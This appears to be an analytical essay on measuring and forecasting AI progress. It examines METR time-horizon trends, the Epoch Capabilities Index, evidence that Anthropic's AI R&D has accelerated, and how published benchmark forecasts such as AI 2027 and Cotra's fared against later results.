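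Epoch AI checked for such effects when it tested for acceleration in April 2026. It ran the test on record-setting models and, separately, on the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. To keep frequent releases from looking like faster progress, it also used the best score available on each day, first holding the score constant between records and then drawing straight lines between them. Its broad conclusions were the same for all four samples.

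*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) projects AI capabilities to 2030 from METR's 80% time horizons, using only the 10 of 32 models whose names in the data contain "gpt". Half of these are versions of GPT-4. The sample excludes OpenAI's o1 and o3 and every Anthropic model, and it has a gap between GPT-4o in May 2024 and August 2025, the period when the trend's slope may have changed.

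The fitted doubling time was about seven months. This choice of sample had little effect on the average slope, since fitting all 32 models gives 6.8 months. But a single line fitted to 2019 through 2025 averages over any change in slope, and the projection depends heavily on the current rate. Horizons at the end of 2030 would be nearly 100 times longer if they doubled every four months after November 2025 than if they doubled every seven.

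### From seven months to 3.6

METR's original 2025 report suggested that progress might have sped up, with horizons doubling every three to five months since 2024. An early 2026 post, *METR Time Horizons*, notes that this estimate rested on only six models. The six hypothetical models used earlier also covered about a year, and their doubling time of four months had an interval from 2.6 to 9 months. With similar scatter, METR's six models could not have ruled out the old seven-month doubling time.

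But METR had proposed a break date, which could be checked against later models. On the task suite that METR introduced in January 2026, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had a horizon of 320 minutes. At the old rate, the horizon would have grown from 60 minutes to only about 146, which is below the interval for Opus 4.5, which starts at 170. This is better evidence than the original six points, because nobody chose the date after seeing the result. However, it compares only two models, and METR had estimated rather than measured the human times for most of the suite's longest tasks.

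The new suite also made progress look faster. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. It then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had already tested. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days (interval 129 to 211) to 131 days. That is about 20% shorter, which means 26% more doublings a year, though METR describes it as 20% more rapid progress.

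| Model | Horizon on the old suite (minutes) | Horizon on the new suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Older models' horizons fell and newer ones' rose, so the trend line became steeper. METR also switched to different software for running the tests, but this explains little of the change, because each of three models tested on the new suite had nearly the same horizon with both programs. METR thinks the added tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

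Any comparison of growth before and after 2023 is especially sensitive to GPT-4's score, because the two periods meet at GPT-4. A lower score makes growth look slower before 2023 and faster afterwards. With the old scores, horizons doubled every 203 days from GPT-2 to the first GPT-4 and every 172 days from there to Opus 4.5, a speed-up of 18%. With the new scores, the figures are 222 and 151 days, a speed-up of 47%. METR did not re-test any model from before 2023, so the 222-day figure also combines scores from the two suites. The doubling time over the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days.

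METR points out that 131 days is within the old interval for the doubling time, but acknowledges that this is less reassuring than it sounds. The interval shows how much the estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas about 100 of the 170 old tasks were kept unchanged. The 131-day estimate was also made before METR removed the mistaken penalty term, which had exaggerated growth.

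Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the 80% horizons grew quickly up to o3 and then seemed to return to their earlier slope. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was on a straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2, while its 50% horizon was well above trend. The two measures had previously moved together, so one reader suspected that noise had lengthened the latest 50% horizons. Failures on easy tasks could produce the same pattern, because they widen the gap between a strong model's two horizons.

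In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months (110 days), or growing tenfold a year. In January, METR had estimated doubling times of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The November figure therefore supports the faster rate but doesn't show that growth has sped up again.

It also comes from much harder tasks, which matters because the best models had nearly exhausted the January suite. But scores from the two suites can't simply be joined into one trend. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours on the old tasks in February, and public models reached up to 27 hours on the new ones by November, which together would imply a doubling time of about eight months. If Opus 4.6's horizon were instead 5 hours 9 minutes, the lowest corrected figure in METR's March note on modelling assumptions, the doubling time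 would be about four months.

Errors in human completion times matter less. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, they always changed the estimate by less than 10%, and even a 10% change would put the November figure between 3.2 and 4.0 months. But the reanalysis does not cover the choice of tasks, which changed the estimate by 20% in January.

The 3.6-month figure also applies to tasks whose results can be checked, and METR included other kinds of work in its update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such results show low ability, but one round of tests can't show how fast that ability is rising.

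### Reasoning models and the Epoch index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks, so it provides a partly separate test. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, roughly twice the earlier rate.

Epoch AI's April comparison also suggests that reasoning models caused the acceleration. On the three measures that showed acceleration, the best-performing statistical model used two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Sorting models by type avoids searching for a break date, but the choice of groups may still reflect hindsight, because reasoning models were already known to have done well by 2026. Developers also began using more computing power to answer each question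 and more reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers) within the same few months, so the two lines can't separate the effects of these changes.

The fourth measure, based on the programming benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. But it has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so a change in the trend might have gone undetected. The three measures that did accelerate are mostly about programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and use the results for training. Progress on tasks without such checks may not have sped up as much.

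### Did Anthropic's progress double in speed?

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR looked for a more recent break in the trend at a single company. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

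The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which includes scores for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the estimates. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analysis choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true rate were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

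The spread from 1.1 to 2.9 is more informative than the interval, which is valid only if the main analysis is right. The ratio also depends on the older slope as much as the newer one. METR's recent line rises by about 29 points a year, so the ratio implies a rise of about 15 a year before October 2025. If the earlier rate was 18, the ratio falls to 1.6. METR lists an unusually slow historical rate as one reason its estimate could be too high. It also suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, which would flatten or steepen the old line depending on which models were affected.

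Readers can't check most of the other evidence because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers speed up. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. The redacted evidence may make a stronger case than AECI does, but it didn't settle the question for those who saw it.

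Rounding had already become an issue in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in the public version of its report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An estimate with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 can't show whether the true figure is above or below 2.

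Much of the argument about the shape of the trend concerns Claude Mythos, the first of a model family larger than Anthropic's Opus models. In spring 2026, Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, but thought the most likely explanations were a fluke, Anthropic catching up with rivals, or an unusually large training run. A score converted to Epoch's scale put Mythos on trend. A commenter pointed out that both charts used Anthropic's data, so they were not independent. The charts differed because Mythos was ahead of Anthropic's own trend but close to the trend for the whole industry, which Anthropic had been trailing.

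By November there were more data points. Mowshowitz (2026) accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in the growth rate. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out, and that including the newest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with several alternative lines and found that a jump combined with a smaller change of slope also fit the data quite well.

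| Models or source | What changes | New growth rate, as a multiple of the old one |
|---|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic's models | Slope, from October 2025 | 1.9 |
| METR, all developers' models | Slope, from October 2025 | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's public models, as described by Mowshowitz | One jump at Mythos | 1 |
| dprkay, without the smaller Sonnet models | Jump at Mythos and a new slope | 1.63 |
| dprkay, with a delay | Jump at Mythos, new slope ten weeks later | 1.69 |

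A later break leaves less data for estimating the new slope. If the models were evenly spaced, moving the break from October 2025 to the release of Mythos in spring 2026, and allowing for a jump there, would roughly double the standard error of the change in slope. There are too few models since then to distinguish well between 1.6 and 1.9. Leaving out the Mythos models doesn't help either. When dprkay removed them, the remaining models improved by 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 points a year of the Mythos line above them. The two lines would soon cross, so at least one of them can't continue.

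Another year of models would make it much easier to tell a single jump from a lasting speed-up. If there was a single jump, Anthropic's index should go back to rising about 15 points a year, whereas METR's new slope implies 29. dprkay guesses that growth was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice the old rate, but also allows that the bends may be noise that happens to match what people expected.

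A real change of slope could also have an older cause, the large-scale training of reasoning models. METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, but calls this very uncertain. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a comment thread still active in 2026, responds to the report by breaking the Epoch index down by company. OpenAI's trend roughly doubled in slope in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did not do so until late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, so the two doublings should not be multiplied into a fourfold increase for the industry. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's break should not be the same effect of reasoning training, arriving later. Both explanations predict the same bend in AECI, so the index can't be used to tell which is right.

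### Acceleration on a scale without fixed units

All these comparisons assume that a point or a doubling represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no scale of AI capability has units of fixed size. A test can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. If four successive models score 1, 4, 9 and 16, progress seems to accelerate. Taking the square roots of those scores gives 1, 2, 3 and 4, which keeps the models in the same order but makes progress seem steady.

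The Epoch index gets its units from an assumed S-shaped relation between capability and benchmark scores. On a typical benchmark, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and going from 50% to 88% as two. Lewis thinks changing this curve would only slightly affect the broad trend. The more serious problem is that people design benchmarks for the models they want to compare. Around 2024, they introduced many tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which suited the new reasoning models. This shift towards the models' strengths may have made progress on the index look faster. Lewis's evidence is that benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones.

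METR's measure may have a similar bend. Its shortest tasks are single steps, while the longer ones require many, so a small gain per step has a much larger effect on long tasks, as it did on the ten-token answers. Lewis finds that METR's scores began rising faster once models solved about 25% of tasks, roughly where the single-step tasks end. Nguyen and Fithian find that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, which could also make horizons grow fast when improvement is steady. If both scales bend at about the same point, their agreement on a speed-up in 2024 is weaker evidence than it seems.

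Lewis also objects to treating a longer horizon as proportionally greater ability. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes, so measured in minutes, the step between these two versions was larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. O'Neill and colleagues treat ability as proportional to horizon when they describe a threefold increase in horizon as making AI three times as capable, and project that AI will be 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 by 2030.

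According to Lewis, Epoch AI holds that its index is linear in capability, or at least in how impressive models are, and that a change in its trend means a real change in the speed of progress. This is an assumption about the scale that can't be tested with the index itself. A commenter replied more generally that people have learned to measure and predict other complex systems. Lewis partly agrees, since early thermometers also differed in the size of a degree until scientists improved both theory and instruments, using each to correct the other. But Lewis doubts that AI measurement will improve as easily, because researchers have few fixed points for calibration comparable to water's freezing and boiling points.

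Comparing companies is a better test of whether a stretched scale caused the bend of 2024. If it did, every company's trend should have steepened as its models passed the same scores. nostalgebraist found that OpenAI's trend steepened while its models were still behind their rivals, so the rivals had already reached those scores, yet Anthropic's trend stayed straight for about another year. This counts against a stretch that affects all models equally, but the scale could still be weighted towards reasoning benchmarks, which would favour whichever company trained reasoning models first.

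The scale could also hide an acceleration in progress. dprkay suggests that the Epoch index may tend to produce straight lines because people build new benchmarks in response to the latest models. If faster progress leads them to write tests that cover a wider range of ability, the index could keep rising at a steady rate even as progress accelerates.

A forecast can avoid part of this problem by predicting when a model will pass a particular test. Relabelling the scale moves the trend and the passing score together, so a given curve still reaches that score on the same date. But relabelling can change which curve looks straight, and so which one a forecaster extends.

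## How published forecasts and backtests turned out

Enough forecasts of particular test scores have reached their target dates to compare them with the actual scores. Some were too high and others too low, sometimes within a single paper.

### Refitting the curve at every past date

A real forecast gives one result after a long wait. A backtest avoids the wait by using past data, and a rolling backtest, such as the one Epoch AI used to compare eight curves, repeats the test for a series of past dates. The analyst sets aside every model released after the first date, fits the curve to the rest, and records how far it misses the next model or group of models. The analyst then moves the date forward, adds the newly included models to the data, and repeats the fit and the scoring.

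METR's original time horizons provide a small example. Each forecast extends an exponential curve drawn through just two models, GPT-2 and the latest model at the time of the forecast.

| Forecast made at the release of | Doubling time so far (days) | Model to predict | Months ahead | Predicted (minutes) | Measured (minutes) | Miss (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 203 | o1 | 21 | 47 | 39 | −0.3 |
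| o1 | 208 | o3 | 4 | 61 | 94 | +0.6 |
| o3 | 197 | GPT-5 | 4 | 140 | 138 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 | 197 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 203 | 289 | +0.5 |

The typical miss is about 0.4 doublings, or a factor of 1.3, and the forecast that reached furthest ahead did better than two of the others. But these four results contain less information than four independent tests would. If o3 scored too high by luck, that score caused the miss in the second row and also raised the forecast in the third. The exercise also benefits from hindsight, because METR measured GPT-2 and GPT-4 in 2025, on tasks that nobody had assembled in March 2023.

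David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) backtested extrapolations over training compute instead of time. Owen fitted curves to the scores of smaller models and used them to predict the scores of models trained with ten times as much compute. The predictions were off by an average of 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks from BIG-bench, and by an average of 18 points for individual BIG-bench tasks.

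Averaging cancels errors that differ from task to task. If the errors were fully independent, an average over 23 tasks would miss by about 4 points (18/√23), so some of the 6-point error in the average must come from errors the tasks share. Owen's forecasts for individual tasks still beat chance, but an 18-point miss is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know when models will pass a particular test.

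Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, asked whether models from different developers could share one curve. Developers differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, so a plot of scores against compute scatters badly when it mixes families. Ruan and colleagues assumed that each family has its own line,

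capability = θ·log(compute) + ν,

with its own θ and ν, and that all families then share the same sigmoid from capability to benchmark score. They estimated capability with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of benchmark scores that account for most of the differences between models.

The first component alone accounts for about 80% of the variance. The remaining 20% leaves more room for surprises than it seems to, because its standard deviation is √0.2 ≈ 45% of the original. Still, curves fitted to weaker models predicted the scores of stronger ones well, and GPT-4's scores on ordinary benchmarks predicted how well it would do as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks over many steps.

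The method fills in missing scores for models from known families, but it is less useful for predicting next year's models. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* that researchers must test a new family on several benchmarks before the method can place it, and that projecting an old family to higher compute ignores the better algorithms that later families will use.

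### Forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues wanted to forecast how well the best model at a given date would perform, even if its developer didn't disclose its compute. They compared six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups and tested each method on the second, third and fourth groups, each time fitting it only to the earlier groups.

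Two methods used a sigmoid to predict the score directly from compute or release date. The other four used an intermediate measure of capability, either the first principal component or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one. Among the methods that started from release date, the typical error was 12.5 points for the direct method, 9.5 for the one using Elo and 8.2 for the one using the principal component.

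The gain didn't come from a better-shaped curve. A straight line from date to Elo, z = c·x + d, followed by a sigmoid from Elo to score, σ(e·z + f), gives

score = σ(e·c·x + e·d + f),

which is again a sigmoid in the date. The two-step method did better because it could use more data. It fitted the link between Elo and score to every model, whereas the direct method used only the few that were the best of their time.

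The researchers chose the Elo-based method, for which nearly every leading model had public data. In February 2025 they published forecasts for three agent benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, RE-Bench and Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. They made one prediction for agents with a simple scaffold (the program that gives a model its tools and prompts) and another for the best publicly reported agents, whose scaffolds are often tuned to the benchmark.

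| Forecast for January 2026 | Predicted | Reported by then | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, best agents | 87% | 81–82% | 5–6 points too high |
| SWE-bench Verified, simple scaffold | 54% | About 74% | 20 points too low |
| Cybench, best agents | 66% | 82% | 16 points too low |

Anthropic itself reported the scores for the best agents. They are for Claude Opus 4.5, except at the top of the SWE-bench range, where the score is for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with many parallel attempts. The 74% is for Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal public scaffold that isn't identical to the one in the forecast.

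The two SWE-bench misses probably have a common cause. When the forecasters collected their data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the issues in their simple scaffold and 62% in the best public one, a gap of 29 points. Their curves implied a gap of 33 points a year later, but the actual gap was about 7. Newer models, trained to reason and use tools, needed much less help from the scaffold. The curve for the best agents also combined gains from better models with gains from better scaffolds, and the scaffold gains were running out. The forecasters had warned that they were leaving out reasoning models and might be too conservative, and two of the three forecasts were.

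The central forecast for when agents would reach 90% was close for SWE-bench, but the Cybench interval missed. The SWE-bench forecast was March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027, and Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The Cybench forecast was December 2026, with an interval starting in April 2026, but Anthropic reported about 93% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, two months before the interval began. The bootstrap used to calculate these intervals did not allow for a new training method.

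The RE-Bench forecast was an average score of 0.73, where 1 is the expert baseline. It is harder to check because METR scores RE-Bench attempts as passes or failures in its time-horizon work, so Opus 4.6's near-perfect record on several of the problems can't be converted to the original scale. The forecast interval for reaching 1 ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so wide that few outcomes could have contradicted it.

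The backtest was fair, but its results did not indicate that forecasts could miss by 16 or 20 points. Some of its test periods lasted only two months, while the published forecasts reached eleven months ahead. It also covered question-and-answer benchmarks rather than agents.

### Too slow in 2022, too fast in 2025

Human forecasters can miss by even more than fitted curves do. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned a forecasting contest with cash prizes on several AI benchmarks. Forecasters could use any method and gave full probability distributions. The best model at the time solved about 7% of MATH, a set of competition problems. The combined forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, but the result was 50.3%, which the forecasters had thought very unlikely. They had expected scores to pass 50% only in 2025. On MMLU, the exam benchmark, they expected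 57.1% and the result was 67.5%.

Progress was faster than expected on other benchmarks, but slower on a test of image classifiers' resistance to deliberate tampering. The MATH result came from Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, which Google published on the day the question closed. The forecast would have looked far better one day earlier. A single release can largely determine how accurate a forecast looks on a fixed date, which is a reason to judge forecasters on many dates and benchmarks.

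*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, missed the other way on its early benchmarks. Part of the timelines model behind it extrapolated METR's time horizons. It divided its weight mainly between an exponential and a superexponential curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes time T, then n doublings take

10·T·(1 − 0.9ⁿ).

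In June 2025, the blogger titotal argued in a detailed critique that this form largely determined the answer. For example, suppose the first doubling takes four months and the target is a horizon of one working month (167 hours).

| Starting horizon | Time to target, plain exponential | Time to target, each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 38 months | 25 months |
| 0.9 seconds | 77 months | 35 months |

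On the superexponential curve, making the starting horizon a thousand times shorter delays the target by only ten months. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the assumed 10% and hardly at all on the starting horizon, which is the part METR measures. titotal also objected that the curve fits the past badly. Run backwards from o3, with the next doubling set at four months, it reaches GPT-2's two-second horizon about eight years earlier, but the actual gap between the two models was just over six years.

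The forecasters replied that they had given weight to both curves, and that they had formed their views and nearly finished the scenario before METR published its graph. That answers the charge that a chart had misled them, but it also means that the curve was more an expression of their beliefs than evidence for them.

Early results fell short of the superexponential forecast. In August 2025, shortly after GPT-5 came out, tdko pointed out on the forum LessWrong that the scenario's superexponential line put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. Opus 4.6, released the following February, had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, still 1.8 doublings short of the four-hour forecast. Noise doesn't explain the whole gap, because METR's alternative success curves at most doubled the 70-minute estimate.

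The scenario also predicted faster coding progress than occurred. It forecast that the best SWE-bench Verified score would reach 85% by the end of August 2025. As tdko noted, the record was about 64% when *AI 2027* came out and 75% in August, so models had made about half the predicted gain. They passed 85% in the spring of 2026, about eight months late, which is a large miss for a forecast made less than five months ahead.

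### Fast progress that did not arrive on time

Greenblatt had thought an eight-hour horizon possible by August 2025 because developers were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning and much larger training runs were starting to work. The same reasoning suggested that SWE-bench would be nearly saturated and that Cybench scores would perhaps reach 75–80%. GPT-5's horizon was 1.8 doublings short of eight hours.

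This forecast, which was based on a theory about causes rather than a fitted curve, was wrong. Both of its premises were correct, since developers did scale up reinforcement learning and run larger training jobs, but the predicted size of the effect was wrong, or perhaps only its timing. Greenblatt found that horizons had grown faster in 2025 than in 2024, when they doubled every 185 days, but thought a one-time bump at o3 could explain the difference.

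He then forecast that time horizons would double about every 170 days for the next two years, which would bring them to two weeks around the start of 2028. He cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. One reader asked whether he was inferring too much from a single release, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 more to be cheap to run than to set records.

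A later measurement partly tests the 170-day forecast. Applied to GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes on METR's January 2026 suite, the forecast gives about 24 hours by 20 November 2026. On that date, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. But they also reported that horizons were doubling every 110 days, which would give nearly 70 hours from the same starting point. The forecast therefore appears to be right about the level but wrong about the growth rate. This is possible only if the two task suites measure on different scales or if growth was uneven.

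Another forecast has so far been too slow. *METR Time Horizons* estimated in early 2026 that horizons were growing tenfold a year. It expected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets and could no longer grow faster than the budgets themselves. The mechanism is plausible and the slowdown could still come in 2027, but the November doubling time of 110 days still amounts to tenfold growth a year.

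### Cotra's two forecasts for the end of 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, wrote two forecasts within eight weeks of the best 50% time horizon at the end of 2026. On 14 January 2026, when Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours, Cotra gave a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Cotra based the median on the long-run exponential trend and raised it a little because growth might have sped up.

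By 5 March, METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year on tasks like those in METR's suite. If her January percentiles came from a bell curve over the number of times the horizon would double, with a standard deviation of about 0.84 doublings, then 100 hours was nearly 2.5 standard deviations above the median, and the January forecast implied less than a 1% chance of exceeding it.

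Cotra had other evidence for so large a change, which would seem excessive if based only on one measurement whose interval spans a factor of 12. Agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and ported a large game, well-specified projects that would take people weeks or months. Opus 4.6 had solved most of METR's longest tasks at least once, and its release in early February left almost eleven months for further progress. Cotra also explicitly declined to take the 12-hour estimate literally.

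The guess still depends heavily on that number. The table projects Opus 4.6's horizon to 31 December, using three estimates of its true value and four doubling times from METR.

| True horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doubling every 196 days (since 2019) | 131 days (since 2023) | 110 days (November estimate) | 89 days (since 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 17 h | 30 h | 42 h | 69 h |
| 7.2 hours | 23 h | 41 h | 57 h | 93 h |
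| 12 hours | 38 h | 68 h | 95 h | 156 h |

Only one of the twelve combinations exceeds 100 hours, the one with the highest starting point and the fastest growth. The January median of 24 hours is near the combination with the lowest starting point and the slowest growth. Values vary down each column because of noise in a single score, and across each row because of uncertainty about the trend. The two spreads are similar in size here because the forecast reached less than a year ahead from a very uncertain last point.

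If METR's November figure is on the same scale, the January forecast was far more accurate than the March guess. The measured 27 hours is close to the January forecast's median. Six more weeks of growth at the November rate would bring the figure to about 35 hours by the end of the year, still within that forecast's range of 15 to 40 hours. The March guess would be too high by a factor of nearly three.

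But the scale has changed, because the new suite contains harder tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR added some estimated to take people far longer than any in the original suite. We can't settle the matter with the old suite, because its longest task takes about 30 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The old suite therefore couldn't reliably distinguish a model with a true horizon of 27 hours from one with a horizon of 100.

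When METR last changed suites, in January, it rescored the same models on both, and among the published examples the changes ranged from a 57% fall to a 55% rise. If the November change was no larger, 27 hours on the new tasks would correspond to between 17 and 64 hours on the old ones. With the remaining weeks of growth added, the March guess would still be too high, but not by much at the upper end of that range.

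METR's own growth rate is more favourable to the March guess. At 110 days per doubling, 27 hours in November implies a record of only 4.4 hours in February, when Opus 4.6 scored 12. There are two simple ways to reconcile these numbers:

- The 12 hours was right for the old tasks, and the new tasks give horizons about 2.7 times shorter. Then 35 hours at the end of the year is equivalent to about 95 hours on the old suite, and Cotra's guess of over 100 was nearly right.
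- The 12 hours was much too high, as several of METR's corrections suggested, and the two suites roughly agree. Then the March guess failed because it started from a bad measurement.

The January forecast matches the published number. If the March forecast missed, the miss came from noise in its starting point or from the change of tasks, because the growth rate it needed was close to the one METR later reported. A score for Opus 4.6 on the new tasks would help decide between these explanations. Without that score, a reader can't say that the January forecast was the better forecast of what Cotra had set out to predict.

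Cotra foresaw part of this difficulty in March, when she doubted that METR's evaluators could build enough comparable tasks to measure horizons through the end of the year, and wondered whether the concept would still make sense at that length. Several people can't easily split the work of debugging one failing test, but they can usually split a month-long project, and nearly always a year-long one. A school test with a hundred short questions takes much longer than one question but is no harder. METR excludes such bundles from its suite, and would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

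If most long projects are partly bundles of smaller tasks, difficulty rises ever more slowly with length, and an agent that can handle 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on projects of any size. Measured horizons would then rise sharply without a matching jump in ability. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months of skilled work. Even if it works only partly, going from 27 hours to "over 100 hours" would require a much smaller gain in ability than the ratio suggests.

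### From benchmark hours to working hours

All the forecasts so far predicted a benchmark score. Many readers want to know what that score implies for real work, which requires a further extrapolation. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (21 November 2026) compared benchmark-based horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal AI use.

Naam converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style time horizons at 80% success. For the same models, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* curve gave ratios of 111 and 114. When Naam instead used the best model available on 1 September, the converted horizon was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of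 about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

The gap is real, but its size depends on the success rate required. OpenAI's November report on research acceleration estimates that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a 50% horizon between two and three hours. METR's 27 hours for the best public models is roughly ten times as long. The comparison is rough, since the models may differ, but most of the difference between a ratio of ten and one of 133 comes from requiring 80% reliability and from the conversion.

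Naam responds to three objections. One is that some of the tasks in the companies' data may be impossible, for instance because the request omits something essential. If 15% of tasks were impossible, a model would have to succeed on 0.80/0.85 = 94% of the feasible ones to succeed on 80% overall. With METR's average steepness of 0.6 in log-odds per doubling of task length, this would shorten the 80% horizon by 2.3 doublings, a factor of five, but the 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.5. If 20% of tasks were impossible, no model could have an 80% horizon. METR's suite contains few such tasks, because its designers check that tasks are self-contained and well specified.

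Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in the comparison. Naam has little data from Anthropic and criticises the company for withholding it. Such a lead could explain why the best-model ratios are four times as large as the same-model ones, but not the figures of 33 and 41, which compare each company's models with themselves.

The third objection is that the Epoch index may be a poor basis for estimating time horizons. The conversion is certainly sensitive to small errors. If a year's rise of 14 points corresponds to a tenfold increase in the horizon, an error of four points nearly doubles or halves the result. But an error would have to be about 21 points, or a year and a half of progress, to account for a factor of 33. None of the three objections seems large enough to explain the gap alone, though impossible tasks and a modest conversion error together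 could remove most of the gap at 80%.

Other evidence also suggests that benchmarks overstate performance at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks taken from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. The index therefore overstated both models and missed a large difference between them. METR has long warned that its tasks are cleaner than paid work and that scores fall when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks. Its time horizons are based on how long a task would take a newcomer without context, such as a freelance contractor, and an employee who knows the project may finish the same task much faster.

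Naam's claim about how fast horizons grow is less secure than his claim about their level. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. But OpenAI reports that success on its two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. At a steepness of 0.6 per doubling, that gain of 1.05 in log-odds amounts to 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one about every four months, which is close to METR's rate. Employees may also have given the agents harder work as they improved, and the success rates would then understate the progress. A company's real-world horizons could be short but grow as fast as the benchmark ones, while its 80% horizon lags because agents occasionally fail on easy or badly specified tasks.

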